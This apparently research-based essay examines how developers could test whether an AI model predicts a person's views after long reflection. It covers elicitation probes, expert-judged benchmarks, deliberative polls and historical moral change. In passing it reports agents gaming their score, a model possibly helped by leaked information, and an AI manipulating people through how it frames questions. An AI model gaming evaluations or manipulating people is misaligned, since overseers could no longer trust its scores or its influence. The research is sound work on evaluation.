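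Agreement among several models might not add much evidence either. Bentham's Bulldog suggests trusting conclusions on which very different approaches agree, but the approaches may be more alike than they look. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each suggest a new system is safe but all rely on the same assumption about how such systems behave. If that assumption is false, all ten could be wrong. Ten models trained on much the same text could likewise agree about Ruth's distant future because of their shared training, even if they are wrong.

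### Two explanations for the same score

A good score on mild reflection is weaker evidence if it has more than one plausible explanation. One explanation, the tracking hypothesis, is that the model has learned how a particular person revises her views, including what kinds of evidence move her and which convictions she will not give up. Another, the style hypothesis, is that it has learned what thoughtful people tend to sound like after reflection. It would then predict that Ruth will reach a qualified view with somewhat more concern for animals, because reflective people often say such things. Ruth did reach such a view after a week, so a model could predict her verdict under either hypothesis.

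In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a similar dispute about language models in general. Some people attribute the models' good performance to human-like abilities, others to shallow pattern matching. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* explains why this matters to developers, who can trust models in situations they cannot check only if the models behave well "for the right reasons".

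Bayes' theorem gives the effect of a test result on the odds between the two hypotheses:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result | tracking) / P(result | style)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If both hypotheses imply that the model will correctly predict 90% of people's one-week views, any result is equally likely under both, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. This holds whether the model gets 18 of 20 predictions right or 18,000 of 20,000.

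Developers need cases where the hypotheses predict different results to tell them apart. Armstrong mentions an image classifier that was trained on photos of wolves on snow and learned to detect the snow. A photo of a husky on snow would reveal this, but more photos of wolves on snow would not. For one-week views, the useful cases are people whose reflection took an unusual turn, such as someone who became less concerned about animals.

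Suppose that for a set of 20 such people, tracking implies a success rate of 90% and style a rate of 70%, and the model gets 18 right. The probability of exactly 18 successes is

tracking: 190 × 0.9^18 × 0.1^2 ≈ 0.285

style: 190 × 0.7^18 × 0.3^2 ≈ 0.028

where 190 is the number of ways to choose which two predictions are wrong. The result favors tracking by about 10 to 1. Someone who began by thinking the hypotheses equally likely should now give tracking a probability of about 91%, and someone who began at 20% should now be at about 72%. This treats the 20 predictions as independent. If all 20 people had attended the same seminar, the model might have got most of them right through one good guess about what the seminar does to people.

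Even if developers were certain that the model revises views as Ruth would over a week, they would not know whether it would do so over a thousand years. It might keep matching her however long the reflection lasts, or it might match her only over periods like those in its training and then diverge. Both possibilities imply the same score on every one-week test, so no such test can change their relative odds. To extend the result to deep reflection, developers have to assume that whatever produces the right predictions over a week keeps working over far longer periods, and that Ruth's way of revising her views stays similar enough for the model to follow.

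Astronomers also make an assumption of this kind. The hypothesis that stars vanish once nobody can observe them fits every observation, but astronomers reject it because it needs an extra law of nature that nothing else suggests. With Ruth, however, there are specific reasons to expect a change. Her copies would have experiences no person has had, and they might change the standards they use to revise their views. A model that had learned her present standards perfectly could then start to predict her views incorrectly.

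Small errors could also build up. If a model predicts a single week of reflection correctly 90% of the time, and each week starts from where the last ended, it will get ten weeks in a row right only about 35% of the time, assuming its errors are independent and never cancel out. Early errors would matter less if reflection converges, because Ruth's copies would reach the same conclusion from slightly different starting points.

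### When only some of the questions have answers

Suppose developers ask two models 100 yes-or-no questions about deep reflection. For simplicity, assume Ruth has only two admissible procedures, farm first and hospital first, which lead to the same answer on 40 questions and opposite answers on the other 60. Model A always answers yes or no. It gives the shared answer on 36 of the 40, and on the other 60 it gives the farm-first answer 45 times and the hospital-first answer 15 times. Model B gives the same answers as Model A on the 40, but on each of the 60 it reports that farm first leads to one answer and hospital first to the other.

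| Answer key | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Farm-first answers to all 100 | 81% | 36% |
| Hospital-first answers to all 100 | 51% | 36% |
| Agreed answers to the 40 | 90% | 90% |

The same answers from Model A score 81% or 51%, depending on which procedure the developers used to write the key. Model B does badly on both keys because it correctly described the split on 60 questions. An accuracy figure has a clear meaning only for the other 40, and developers would have to know which 40 those are. Model A gets 36 of those 40 right, but it would be misleading to call it 90% accurate on deep reflection. If Ruth picked one of the 100 questions at random and took Model A's reply as the single correct answer, she would be right 36% of the time.

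On the other 60 questions, a model should report which procedures lead to which answers. Ruth might then decide, for instance, that a week of feeding pigs would make her a poor judge, and discount the farm. The word "indeterminate" alone would not help her do this, and a percentage would suggest that someone had found a sensible way to count procedures. Developers could in principle grade these reports too, because each fully specified procedure has its own output.

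The easy-to-hard experiments give little reason to expect a model to behave like Model B. The researchers chose tasks with an answer key, so a model that reported a split would have scored lower. Success on those tasks might be some evidence about the 40 questions, but it does not show that a model would recognize the other 60.

A question without a single correct answer can still have wrong answers. Armstrong discusses how an AI system might get uncoerced feedback from a reliably informed person in a complicated situation. He allows that there may be no single best way, but says that many ways are terrible and some are clearly better than others. Some of Ruth's procedures might ban pig experiments, while others might allow them only for fatal diseases. An open-ended answer that allowed them for testing lipstick would then be wrong according to both groups. Developers would have good reason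 to avoid a training method that tended to produce such answers.

### Whether failure counts for more than success

Failure on questions with known answers seems to count heavily against a method, while success seems to count only slightly in its favor. A method that cannot predict what Ruth will think in a week seems unlikely to predict what she would think in a thousand years. But a method that can predict what she will think in a week may only have learned the right style.

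Invented numbers show how this could be true. Suppose a method that works for deep reflection has a 95% chance of doing well on mild reflection, and a method that doesn't work for deep reflection still has a 60% chance. A developer starts out 30% confident that her method works for deep reflection. If it does well on mild reflection, her confidence should rise to about 40%. If it does badly, her confidence should fall to about 5%. Success changes her confidence less because it was likely whether or not the method works for deep reflection.

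The test on 20 people has the same feature. Each correct prediction multiplies the odds in favor of tracking by about 1.3, and each wrong one divides them by 3, so it takes more than four hits to make up for one miss. But suppose the cases were so hard that the expected success rate was only 30% under tracking and 10% under style. Each hit would then triple the odds in favor of tracking, and each miss would reduce them by only about a fifth. Misses therefore count for more than hits on tests that a superficial method can easily pass, but the asymmetry reverses on tests that such a method would usually fail.

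Developers can accidentally make a hard test easy. The more they choose methods by their score on a test, the more likely a method with no merit is to score well on it, as when the agents in Wen and colleagues' study found ways to game their score. Armstrong has a similar worry about image classifiers. A classifier trained on enough pictures of wolves and dogs will pass a test meant to catch reliance on snow, but only because the test pictures no longer differ much from the ones it was trained on.

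The claim about failure assumes that deep reflection is harder to predict than mild reflection, but in one respect it could be easier. What Ruth thinks after a week may depend on her mood or on how persuasive the surgeon was. If her reflection converges, such accidents won't affect her final view. Forecasters in London can be confident that next July will be warmer than next January, even though they can't say whether it will rain on the third of July. Similarly, a model could correctly predict Ruth's final view even if it were often wrong about what she will think next week.

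A method may also fail because of how researchers applied it. Weak-to-strong training recovered little of the performance gap on chatbot preferences in 2023, but the agents in Wen and colleagues' study later recovered nearly all of it, using other models and a lot of feedback from the answer key. Giving up on the approach because of the first result would have been premature.

### Fidelity to a way of reasoning

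A third position uses fidelity to a person's or community's own way of reasoning as the standard, in place of correct answers. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith treats philosophy as a way of extending concepts to unfamiliar cases. Even where no way of extending them is objectively correct, people can care which one an AI system uses, because they want it to reason in a way they recognize as their own. He calls this human-like philosophy and defines it as the kind humans would endorse on reflection. If human ways of doing ethics are partly an accident of human psychology, teaching them to an AI system would be more like raising someone in a particular culture than like teaching it mathematics.

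Carlsmith separates the capability to do human-like philosophy from the disposition to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to have the capability, and worries more about whether they will reason this way. A model's score at predicting Ruth's views is evidence about its capability, but much weaker evidence about how it would reason if someone let it act on its own conclusions.

His main example of a case where the disposition matters is manipulation. A very capable system may be able to tell that a person's answer will depend on how it puts the question. It then cannot find out whether it is manipulating her just by asking, because it has to choose how to ask. Developers would face much the same problem if they had to choose whether to send Ruth to the farm or the hospital before asking what she thinks.

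On this position, mild reflection is useful evidence even if every deep question is indeterminate. It can support the claim that a model revises its views as Ruth does, and testing that claim does not require a known correct answer to the thousand-year question. Carlsmith recommends letting AI systems reflect on their ethical views, and perhaps modify themselves, in a safely contained setting to see how they generalize. He also wants tools that let people evaluate a system's reasoning directly, without relying only on its conclusions.

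Others have proposed explicit rules for deciding what to do when no fixed set of values can serve as the answer. In *The Pursuit of Happiness* (2020), Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms consider people with no common scale for comparing how much something matters to each of them. Suppose Ruth and a colleague want the same week off. Each estimates how much is at stake for herself compared with the other, and they take turns adjusting their estimates until they agree. The agreed estimate is a convention, and it might have been different if they had started from other estimates.

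Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), asks how someone should decide when she expects her values to change. He proposes combining the values of her past, present and future selves, with more weight for future selves who share more of her present beliefs, hopes and values. Suppose Ruth today rates banning pig experiments at 3 out of 10 and allowing them at 7, while a future Ruth would rate them at 9 and 4. With equal weights, the ban wins by 6 to 5.5. If today's Ruth gets three quarters of the weight, allowing the experiments wins by 6.25 to 4.5. A Ruth who had thought for a thousand years might have so little in common with Ruth today that her ratings would get very little weight.

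In Abram Demski's proposal, recursive quantilization, people first describe several groups of AI systems that they think are likely to behave well. Systems drawn from these groups then judge one another and propose new groups, and the process repeats until another round makes no difference. People can always add a further round, so no judgment has to be final.

Researchers could check whether a system follows any of these rules correctly. Checking whether the rule is the right one for Ruth would be harder, because other starting estimates, weights or initial groups could give a different result, and she may have no settled view about which to use.

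### Whether fidelity has a held-out answer

For mild reflection, developers can check a model's predictions against how a person's views actually change. They could record how Ruth changes her mind during the week, with the reasons she gives, and withhold part of the record from the model to test its predictions. They could also check whether the model interprets a particular reason correctly. If it attributes her stricter view to her discovery that the pigs were awake, it should be able to predict how she will react to a laboratory that always uses full anesthesia. The developers can then tell her about such a laboratory and compare her reaction with the prediction.

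The original difficulty returns for deep reflection because Carlsmith defines human-like philosophy by what people would endorse on reflection. A complete check would therefore require knowing what they would endorse, which is what the developers wanted the model to tell them. Carlsmith also accepts that people may have no clear sense of their own method. Ruth may trust both calm study and close contact with animals. If these led her copies in different directions over a century, there might be no fact about which a faithful model should follow.

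Fidelity is still easier to check than a distant conclusion, because developers can check it one step at a time. Ruth can read a short piece of reasoning and say whether she would accept it, even if she has no idea where ten thousand such steps would lead. But some later steps may make sense only to someone who has already thought for nine hundred years, and Ruth's reaction to those steps would be a poor guide to whether they were faithful.

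How much this matters depends on what the system is for. Carlsmith doesn't think developers should try to build AI systems that they would trust to reflect without limit and then act on the resulting values. He also doesn't think a system's concepts have to match people's exactly, as long as it behaves safely in the situations it actually encounters. In his view, people need to take the next few steps well but don't need to know the whole path. Developers could check many of those steps against what people think after mild reflection, though not in situations too complicated for anyone to understand. A system that acted on Ruth's thousand-year view would have to stay faithful to her long past the point where she could confirm that it was.

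## How elicitation methods behave on questions without an agreed answer

No experiment can follow a person through a thousand years of reflection, but researchers can measure how confident a model is on questions that divide people today. An elicitation method gets a model to report what it knows, with few or no labels for the questions of interest. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that earlier tests made these methods look better than they are, partly because every question had a well-defined answer. They therefore built a test in which only some questions have one.

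### Mathematics mixed with politics

One part of the test consists of solutions to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. Each problem comes with one correct and one incorrect solution, both written by language models. The other part consists of political claims typical of American liberals or conservatives. The researchers had GPT-4o mini rewrite these claims so that each one answered a question and contained nothing that anyone could objectively mark right or wrong. One claim is that the law should treat the right to bear arms as a basic part of personal liberty.

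Canavan and colleagues used the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, with no chatbot training. The model judged each claim without first writing out any reasoning. Each elicitation method turns the model's response to a claim into a truth score. Ideally, correct solutions would get very high scores, incorrect solutions very low ones, and political claims something in between.

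Some methods use the model's next word. Others use a probe, a simple formula that calculates a score from the model's internal activity. The main methods were:

- **Zero-shot prompting** presents a claim and compares how likely the model is to continue with "true" or with "false".
- **Bootstrapped few-shot prompting** puts several labeled examples before the claim. The labels are the model's own earlier guesses, and the process repeats for several rounds.
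- **Contrast-consistent search (CCS)** shows the model each claim twice, once marked true and once marked false, and looks for a probe that gives the two versions confident and opposite scores.
- **Principal component analysis (PCA)** uses the same pairs, but takes the direction in which the model's activity differs most between the two versions.
- **An easy-to-hard probe** learns from correctly labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that it will also work on harder claims.

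The researchers also combined CCS with easy-to-hard training, and pooled the scores of up to 256 probes.

CCS illustrates why a method might be overconfident about politics. Collin Burns, later the lead author of the weak-to-strong paper, developed it with three colleagues in 2022. If p is the probability of truth that the probe gives a claim marked true, and r is the probability it gives the same claim marked false, training tries to minimize

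(p + r − 1)² + min(p, r)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when either probability is 0. A probe that gives both versions of a political claim 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, while a probe that gives one version 1 and the other 0 has a loss of 0, whichever version gets the 1. The second term makes sense if every claim is either true or false, but it penalizes the intermediate scores that Canavan and colleagues wanted for political claims.

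### Ranking and relative confidence

The researchers used two measures. The first, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution gets a higher truth score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a method can do well on it without giving any solution a confident score. The researchers used it only for the mathematics.

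The second measure, relative confidence, compares how widely the scores spread on the two kinds of claim. Let G be the mathematics scores and P the political ones, and mix them in equal parts. Relative confidence is the share of the mixture's variance that comes from variation within the mathematics scores:

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(mean of G − mean of P)²]

If a method scores every correct solution +2 and every incorrect one −2, G has a mean of 0 and a variance of 4. The table gives the relative confidence for four invented sets of political scores.

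| Political scores | Relative confidence |
|---|---|
| All 0 | 100% |
| Half +2, half −2 | 50% |
| All +6 | 18% |
| All +2 | 67% |

The first row is the ideal result. In the second, the method is as confident about politics as about mathematics. In the third, it has mostly learned to tell the two subjects apart. The last row shows a weakness in the measure, since a method that marked every political claim as true would score 67%, even though it was as confident about each claim as about correct arithmetic.

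Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematical claims, but none of the unsupervised, easy-to-hard or combined methods reached a relative confidence of 60%. If the political and mathematical claims had the same average score, a relative confidence below 60% would mean that the political scores were spread at least 82% as widely as the mathematical ones.

Methods failed in different ways. CCS separated the mathematics from the politics, as in the third row. A pooled set of PCA probes ranked the solutions less well than it could have. Bootstrapped few-shot prompting ranked them well but was overconfident about politics. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account from March 2026, adds that this method ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. Its use of its own guesses as examples may have contributed, because if the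 first guesses lean liberal, the examples in the next round make that pattern look like the rule for answering.

Canavan and colleagues also built two upper-bound baselines using labels that the other methods lacked. One was a prompt whose examples included correct labels for mathematics and the word "indeterminate" for political claims. The other was a probe trained on correct labels for mathematics and a target of 0.5 for politics. The probe's scores, which they present as their example of good performance, suggest that the model's internal activity contains enough information to produce the desired scores, and that the other methods failed to extract it without labels.

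The ceiling probe may not have learned to recognize indeterminacy, however. A question about gun law looks nothing like a word problem, so a probe could get the right scores by detecting the subject. That would not help with Ruth's questions, which can share a subject and still differ in whether they have a single answer. Her procedures might all give the same answer to "May a laboratory hurt pigs for no purpose?" but different answers to "May it use pigs to study a fatal disease?" To train a similar ceiling for her, developers would already have to know which of her questions had no single answer.

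Even the unsupervised methods in this study used some correct answers. A probe finds a direction in the model's activity, but its training doesn't determine which end means "true", so the researchers chose whichever end gave the higher AUROC. They chose which layer to read by checking where CCS worked best on ordinary mathematics problems. Developers asking about deep reflection would have to make both choices using a different set of questions.

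### Political leaning in place of truth

A method could give a confident wrong score because it measures truth inaccurately or because it measures something else. Canavan and colleagues tested for the second problem with LIAR, a dataset of statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement has one label for factual accuracy and another for political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated.

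This test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the correctness labels, as they should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method except pooled PCA probes still gave answers that matched the leaning labels better. Pooling did not solve the problem in general, because the same probes failed on a dataset of news comments. The prompt there asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, but most methods' answers matched the toxicity labels at least as well as the labels for explicit content.

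The researchers suggest that these methods find whichever feature is most salient to the model, meaning the one that stands out most in its internal activity. They also tested the methods on mathematics problems with added distractions. When the prompt mentioned that a professor favored one of two solutions, chosen at random, most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Unusual punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. Salience is a plausible explanation, but the researchers did not measure it separately. They inferred that a feature was salient because the methods picked it up.

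Canavan and colleagues could see that methods were sorting the statements in LIAR by political leaning instead of correctness only because the dataset has labels for both. Without the correctness labels, such a method would produce clear, consistent and confident answers that developers might take for judgments of fact. Comparing methods would not have helped much, since most made the same mistake. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can stay "silent" until they cause serious harm.

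Suppose developers use one of these methods to sort claims about what Ruth would endorse after a thousand years, but it actually measures how compassionate each claim sounds. The method would probably do well on her one-week views, because she became more concerned about pigs during her week of reading. It would also give a definite verdict on every question about deep reflection, including any on which her procedures disagree. A method applied to factual statements could at least detect whether they are true, even if political leaning is easier to detect, but an indeterminate question has no correct verdict that the method could detect instead of compassionate wording.

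### How far the results reach

Canavan and colleagues point out that weak-to-strong methods rely on confidence terms similar to those in the techniques they tested. The confidence term that Burns and colleagues used might therefore also make a student model too sure about political claims, but Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or any weak-to-strong method.

The Llama 3.1 models date from 2024 and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. No one seems to have published a repeat of the political test on current models. A newer model that can reason before it replies might readily write that a claim about gun rights is a matter of values, but a probe that reads its internal activity could still fail to distinguish political leaning from truth.

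The prompt is another reason for caution. It ended with the words "I think this claim is", and a pretrained model predicts how a text continues. A high score for "true" after a political claim may therefore reflect a prediction of what the writer of such a text would think. The score would still be a bad measure of truth, but it would not show that the model itself holds a confident political view.

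The most contested assumption is that the political claims have no correct answers. Many moral realists think some of these claims are true. Even without realism, all of a person's admissible procedures might lead to the same view on some of these issues, which would give those questions a correct answer for that person. But even if correct answers exist, middling scores could still be right if the model has no good way to find them. A realist who objects to the test would need to argue that the model can tell which claims are true. Even a realist who thinks the liberal answers are all correct should not trust a method that reaches them by detecting that they are liberal.

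A middling score also does not distinguish a question whose answer the model does not know from one that has no single answer. Canavan and colleagues put questions that are too hard and questions that are too ambiguous in one category, which is reasonable if the aim is to avoid overconfidence. But the difference matters for extrapolated values, and Ruth would want to know which kind of question she had, because more research might settle a hard question but not an ambiguous one.

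### Expert judgment as an answer key

Researchers who want to score a model on a disputed question can ask experts and treat their judgment as correct. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this for AI safety research proposals. Each item in their benchmark pairs two proposals, and the model has to pick the one an experienced researcher preferred. They write that human judgment has to serve as the ground truth on the tasks that are hardest to verify.

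Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, agreed little when they first scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone for about six minutes and again after discussing it in pairs for about four. Before the discussions, researchers from different pairs agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely more often than expected by chance.

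Discussion increased agreement between the pairs only on judgments the researchers said they were strongly confident about, from 59% to 68%. Across all judgments, agreement fell from 53% to 49%, a change small enough to be chance. Baig and colleagues found that some disagreements came from misreading a proposal and others from different views about which techniques would work. Two separate conversations about the same proposals did not generally lead to the same conclusion, but a few minutes of talk between different people is weak evidence about how one person's long reflection would turn out.

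To get a usable answer key, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other experts agree with the labels on these pairs 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time and was the only model to beat chance by more than the margin of error, though only narrowly.

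Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with the experts, since Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions.

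Some of the models' errors had little to do with the quality of the proposals. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. When given examples of the researchers' past preferences, models often looked for techniques that particular researchers liked, which could raise a model's score without making it better at judging research.

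### What agreement with experts measures

The 77% is a measure of how often experts agree, and it equals their accuracy only if the labels are always right. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, that each expert identifies it with probability q, and that their mistakes are independent. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

probability of agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

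This comes to 0.77 when q is about 0.87. A model that always picked the better proposal would then agree with the labels only 87% of the time, and the benchmark would count its other answers as mistakes. If the experts had all learned the same bad habits, their mistakes would not be independent, and they could agree 77% of the time while being much less accurate.

Researchers who trained in similar places may also have similar tastes, so they could agree 77% of the time even if neither proposal in a pair is better. High agreement shows that there is something for a model to predict, but not whether it is the quality of the research or the taste of the judges.

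In research, judgment can also be tested by experiment. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, scored models by the results another AI system got from running the experiments they designed. On eight tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human experts to reach the same result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken the lead, but he doubts how well the benchmark measures research taste and suspects that leaked information may have helped the model. The best models beat human experts when experiments determine the score, but trail them when the score depends on experts' preferences. This does not show that the experts are wrong, because designing experiments and comparing written proposals are different skills.

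*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and measured how closely their proposals matched what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models got the broad directions right but did much worse on specific approaches. The answer key here is what researchers chose to do, which might not have been the best thing to do.

Someone could eventually carry out both proposals in a TASTE pair and compare the results, which would give some evidence about whether the experts had chosen well, but there is no comparable test for two verdicts about what Ruth would endorse after a thousand years. A model could learn to match labels from a panel of moral philosophers, but a high score would show only that it could predict the panel. If the developers kept only the questions on which the panel strongly agreed, as Baig and colleagues did with proposals,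 they would probably lose most of the questions that made Ruth want to know her extrapolated view.

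## What can stand in for the missing answer, and how far

Developers cannot check a model's answer about Ruth's thousand-year view, but they can check its answers to related questions. The most obvious question is what people think after a few days of deliberation, because researchers can ask them.

### Opinions after a few days of deliberation

In a deliberative poll, organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced reading, let them discuss the subject and put questions to experts, and then survey them again. Developers can hold out the answers to the second survey. If a model predicted them well, that would show it can predict how people's views change over a few days of this particular procedure.

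Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tried this with a 2017 poll on whether South Korea should resume building two nuclear reactors. They had six language models each play 498 people from the first survey, based on each person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated citizens read short summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in groups of six. The table gives the percentage in favor of resuming construction, among those who took a side.

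| | Before any information | After reading | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57 | 59 | 59 |
| Six models, lowest to highest | 29 to 89 | 34 to 63 | 31 to 49 |

All six models ended with a majority against construction, although the real panel was in favor. A prediction of no change from the first survey would have missed the final figure by about 2 points, while the closest model missed it by 10. All six models correctly stated the panel's recommendation when the researchers asked them directly, so they had the information. The researchers also gave the plant a fictional name to stop the models from using this information, but no model came more than 2 points closer to the final figure.

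*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) compares participants simulated by five models with the real participants in America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 American voters deliberated on national policy. The comparison included five questions about supporters of the opposing party. On a scale from 0 to 10, the real participants became less hostile by 0.21 points, while GPT-5.1's simulated participants became more hostile by 0.50 points. Three other models' participants became less hostile by 1.04 to 1.42 points, and DeepSeek V3's hardly changed.

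Wali and Tayyab then replaced the policy briefing with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as pasta, gardening and chess. Hostility fell by 0.75 points for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the two models they tested this way. A model's simulated opinions can therefore move in the right direction without any relevant argument, and a test that scored only direction would count this as a success.

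Neither study rules out that a model could learn to predict the results of deliberation. The researchers asked models to play people from thin descriptions, not to make forecasts, and they did not train any model on people's views after deliberation, which is the first step of the argument about Ruth. Jang and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning modes. Wali and Tayyab gave their models only the briefing, whereas the real participants also had moderated discussions and sessions with experts. But the results show that developers cannot assume a capable model will do well even on mild reflection.

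The Korean comparison is also about a group, while Ruth wants to know about herself. A panel's average can stay the same while many members change sides in opposite directions. Jang and colleagues could not check for this because the organizers had not released individual answers from the later surveys.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used deliberative polls to study a model's influence on people. 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six chatbots, most of them about policy proposals from earlier polls. Across 65 proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in the polls. A control group that talked to the chatbots about travel showed no such pattern. A chatbot could have this effect without being able to predict it, so the result doesn't show that the models would do well on Ruth's week.

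Hewitt and colleagues left out some subjects, such as immigration, because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. This kind of answer key can therefore go out of date. It may also depend on who took part. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), an analysis of three large deliberative polls, found that deliberation can lead to either polarization or consensus, depending on the issue, the arguments people raise and their initial opinions. Developers would have to run the same poll several times to learn how much of a model's error comes from chance differences between runs.

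Researchers could use the same approach to test a guess from an online discussion of AI alignment. One participant guessed that, after a day of reflection, another participant's moral judgments about possible futures would be closer to those of Claude 4 Opus, a 2025 model from Anthropic, than to most people's judgments after the same amount of reflection. To test this for Ruth, researchers could ask her and 200 other people to rate 30 possible futures after a day's thought. The model would rate the same futures without seeing Ruth's ratings. If its ratings were closer to Ruth's than those of more than 100 of the 200 people, the guess would be right about her.

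A model could pass this test by giving ratings near the average. If people's ratings of a future have variance σ², the expected squared difference between two random people's ratings is 2σ², but between one person's rating and the average it is only σ². So the researchers should also check whether the model's ratings are closer to Ruth's than the average of the 200 ratings is.

The person who made the guess thought the comparison would probably come out differently after much longer reflection. They were about 70% confident that most people would end up close to one another, and closer to the other participant than to the model. If they are right on both counts, a model could do very well on one-day judgments and still be a worse guide to deep reflection than an ordinary person who had reflected for as long.

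### Tasks for experts and finished projects

Bowkis and colleagues warned that nobody can validate a training proxy without some way to grade performance on the true task. They suggest two stand-ins for experiments on this problem. The first is a task that an expert can judge easily but a novice cannot. Novices supervise the model, and researchers use the expert's judgment to measure how well that worked. The second is a research project that finished after the model's training data ends. Researchers give the model the project's early notes and code but hold out the results.

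A values version of the first stand-in could use the same people as both novices and experts. Suppose 1,000 people give their views on pig experiments on Monday and again after a week of reading, and the two sets of views match 70% of the time. Suppose also that a model trained on the Monday views correctly predicts new people's later views 76% of the time, and a model trained on the later views does so 82% of the time. With the Monday views as the weak supervisor, the performance gap recovered is (76 − 70) / (82 − 70), or 0.5. This experiment would directly test whether a model can learn from Ruth's present opinions what she is trying to get right.

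To test a longer period, the researchers could use an expert who has studied animal pain for ten years. She can tell whether an argument gets the biology wrong, and a model that learned from novices' labels to spot such mistakes would have learned something useful to Ruth. But even if the expert has also concluded that the experiments should stop, Ruth might not reach the same conclusion after ten years of study.

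For the second stand-in, developers need reflection that someone completed after the model's training cutoff. They could use a citizens' assembly that has just reported, or philosophers who have recently changed their minds in print. The model would read everything a philosopher had published up to the cutoff and predict what she now thinks. The cutoff matters because a model that has read about the outcome, as all six models in the Korean study had, may recall it instead of predicting it.

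These tests could cover most of a working life, which is about as long as one person can reflect. But people who publish their changes of mind are unusual, so success with them might not carry over to Ruth. A finished research project also differs from finished reflection, because other scientists can often check the project's result by repeating it, while a philosopher's final view may only be the one she held when she stopped working on the subject.

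### Moral change over centuries

Societies leave records that cover much longer periods. In 2024, Tianyi Qiu and colleagues released ProgressGym, a set of tests based on nine centuries of text, along with language models adapted to individual centuries. One task is to predict how values will change from how they have changed so far, and the held-out answers come from later periods.

The researchers made these historical models by training a modern model, Llama 3, further on old texts, so some knowledge of later opinion may remain. Others have since trained models from scratch on text written before a chosen date. This removes most of that knowledge, although some can still get in through misdated documents or notes by modern editors. It also leaves much less text to train on, and a weak model's failure to predict moral change might be little evidence of what a stronger one could do.

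There are also few independent cases. Nine centuries contain only eight transitions from one century to the next, and many of the best-known moral changes shared causes. A model that always predicted concern for more groups of people would correctly predict both the abolition of slavery and votes for women. To find out whether a model had learned more than that, researchers would need cases that do not fit the pattern.

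Eugenics is one such case, and it also illustrates the objection that later opinion is not necessarily better. Suppose a model that has read nothing written after 1880 predicts that many educated people in 1920 will want to stop those they consider unfit from having children. It would get full marks, because eugenics had wide support in Britain and the United States by then. A model that predicted people would reject the idea as cruel would lose marks, even though most people now hold that view.

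Researchers can't fix the answer key by including only changes that people still approve of, because they would then be scoring the model on agreement with the present. Researchers who did this in 1920 might have included eugenics. Including only changes that lasted would not work either, since slavery lasted for thousands of years. A historical score therefore measures only how well a model predicts moral change.

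Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, observe that past majorities have supported exclusionary norms that violated their own moral standards. This suggests a more limited way of marking. When people defended a practice with a false claim, such as that its victims felt little pain, researchers can mark the claim as false without deciding which century had the better values. They cannot do this when people agreed on the facts but weighed them differently.

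A historical test covers centuries of change across generations, rather than centuries of reflection by one person. The people of 1900 were mostly descendants of the people of 1700 and had grown up with different schools, laws and machines. Ruth's copies would keep her memories and temperament, so they might change less than a society does, or in a different direction.

### Facts and skills that reflection needs

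Kazeev and Phan argue that part of coherent extrapolated volition can be checked today. A system that works out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster has to get its facts right and reason competently. They propose measuring factual accuracy with forecasting scores and calibration tests. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the claims it gives an 80% probability turn out to be true. They would measure competence by results, such as whether a medical recommendation makes patients healthier, and would choose the measure of success in advance. They would not base either score on people's approval, because people often reward answers that agree with what they already believe.

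In Ruth's case, developers could hold out facts about the experiments, such as whether the pigs were awake and whether another method would have worked. If a model gets these wrong, developers have little reason to trust its account of what a better-informed Ruth would think. If it gets them right, it has passed a necessary test, but two models that get the same facts right could still make different predictions about how much weight she would come to give a pig's pain.

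Developers can test a little more by asking conditional questions. Before Ruth starts reading, they could ask her what she would think if the pigs turned out to be awake, and have a model predict what she will think once she learns that they were. They could then compare both predictions with her actual reaction. Kazeev and Phan consider conditional questions only a partial improvement on asking for approval, since people's existing beliefs can still distort their answers.

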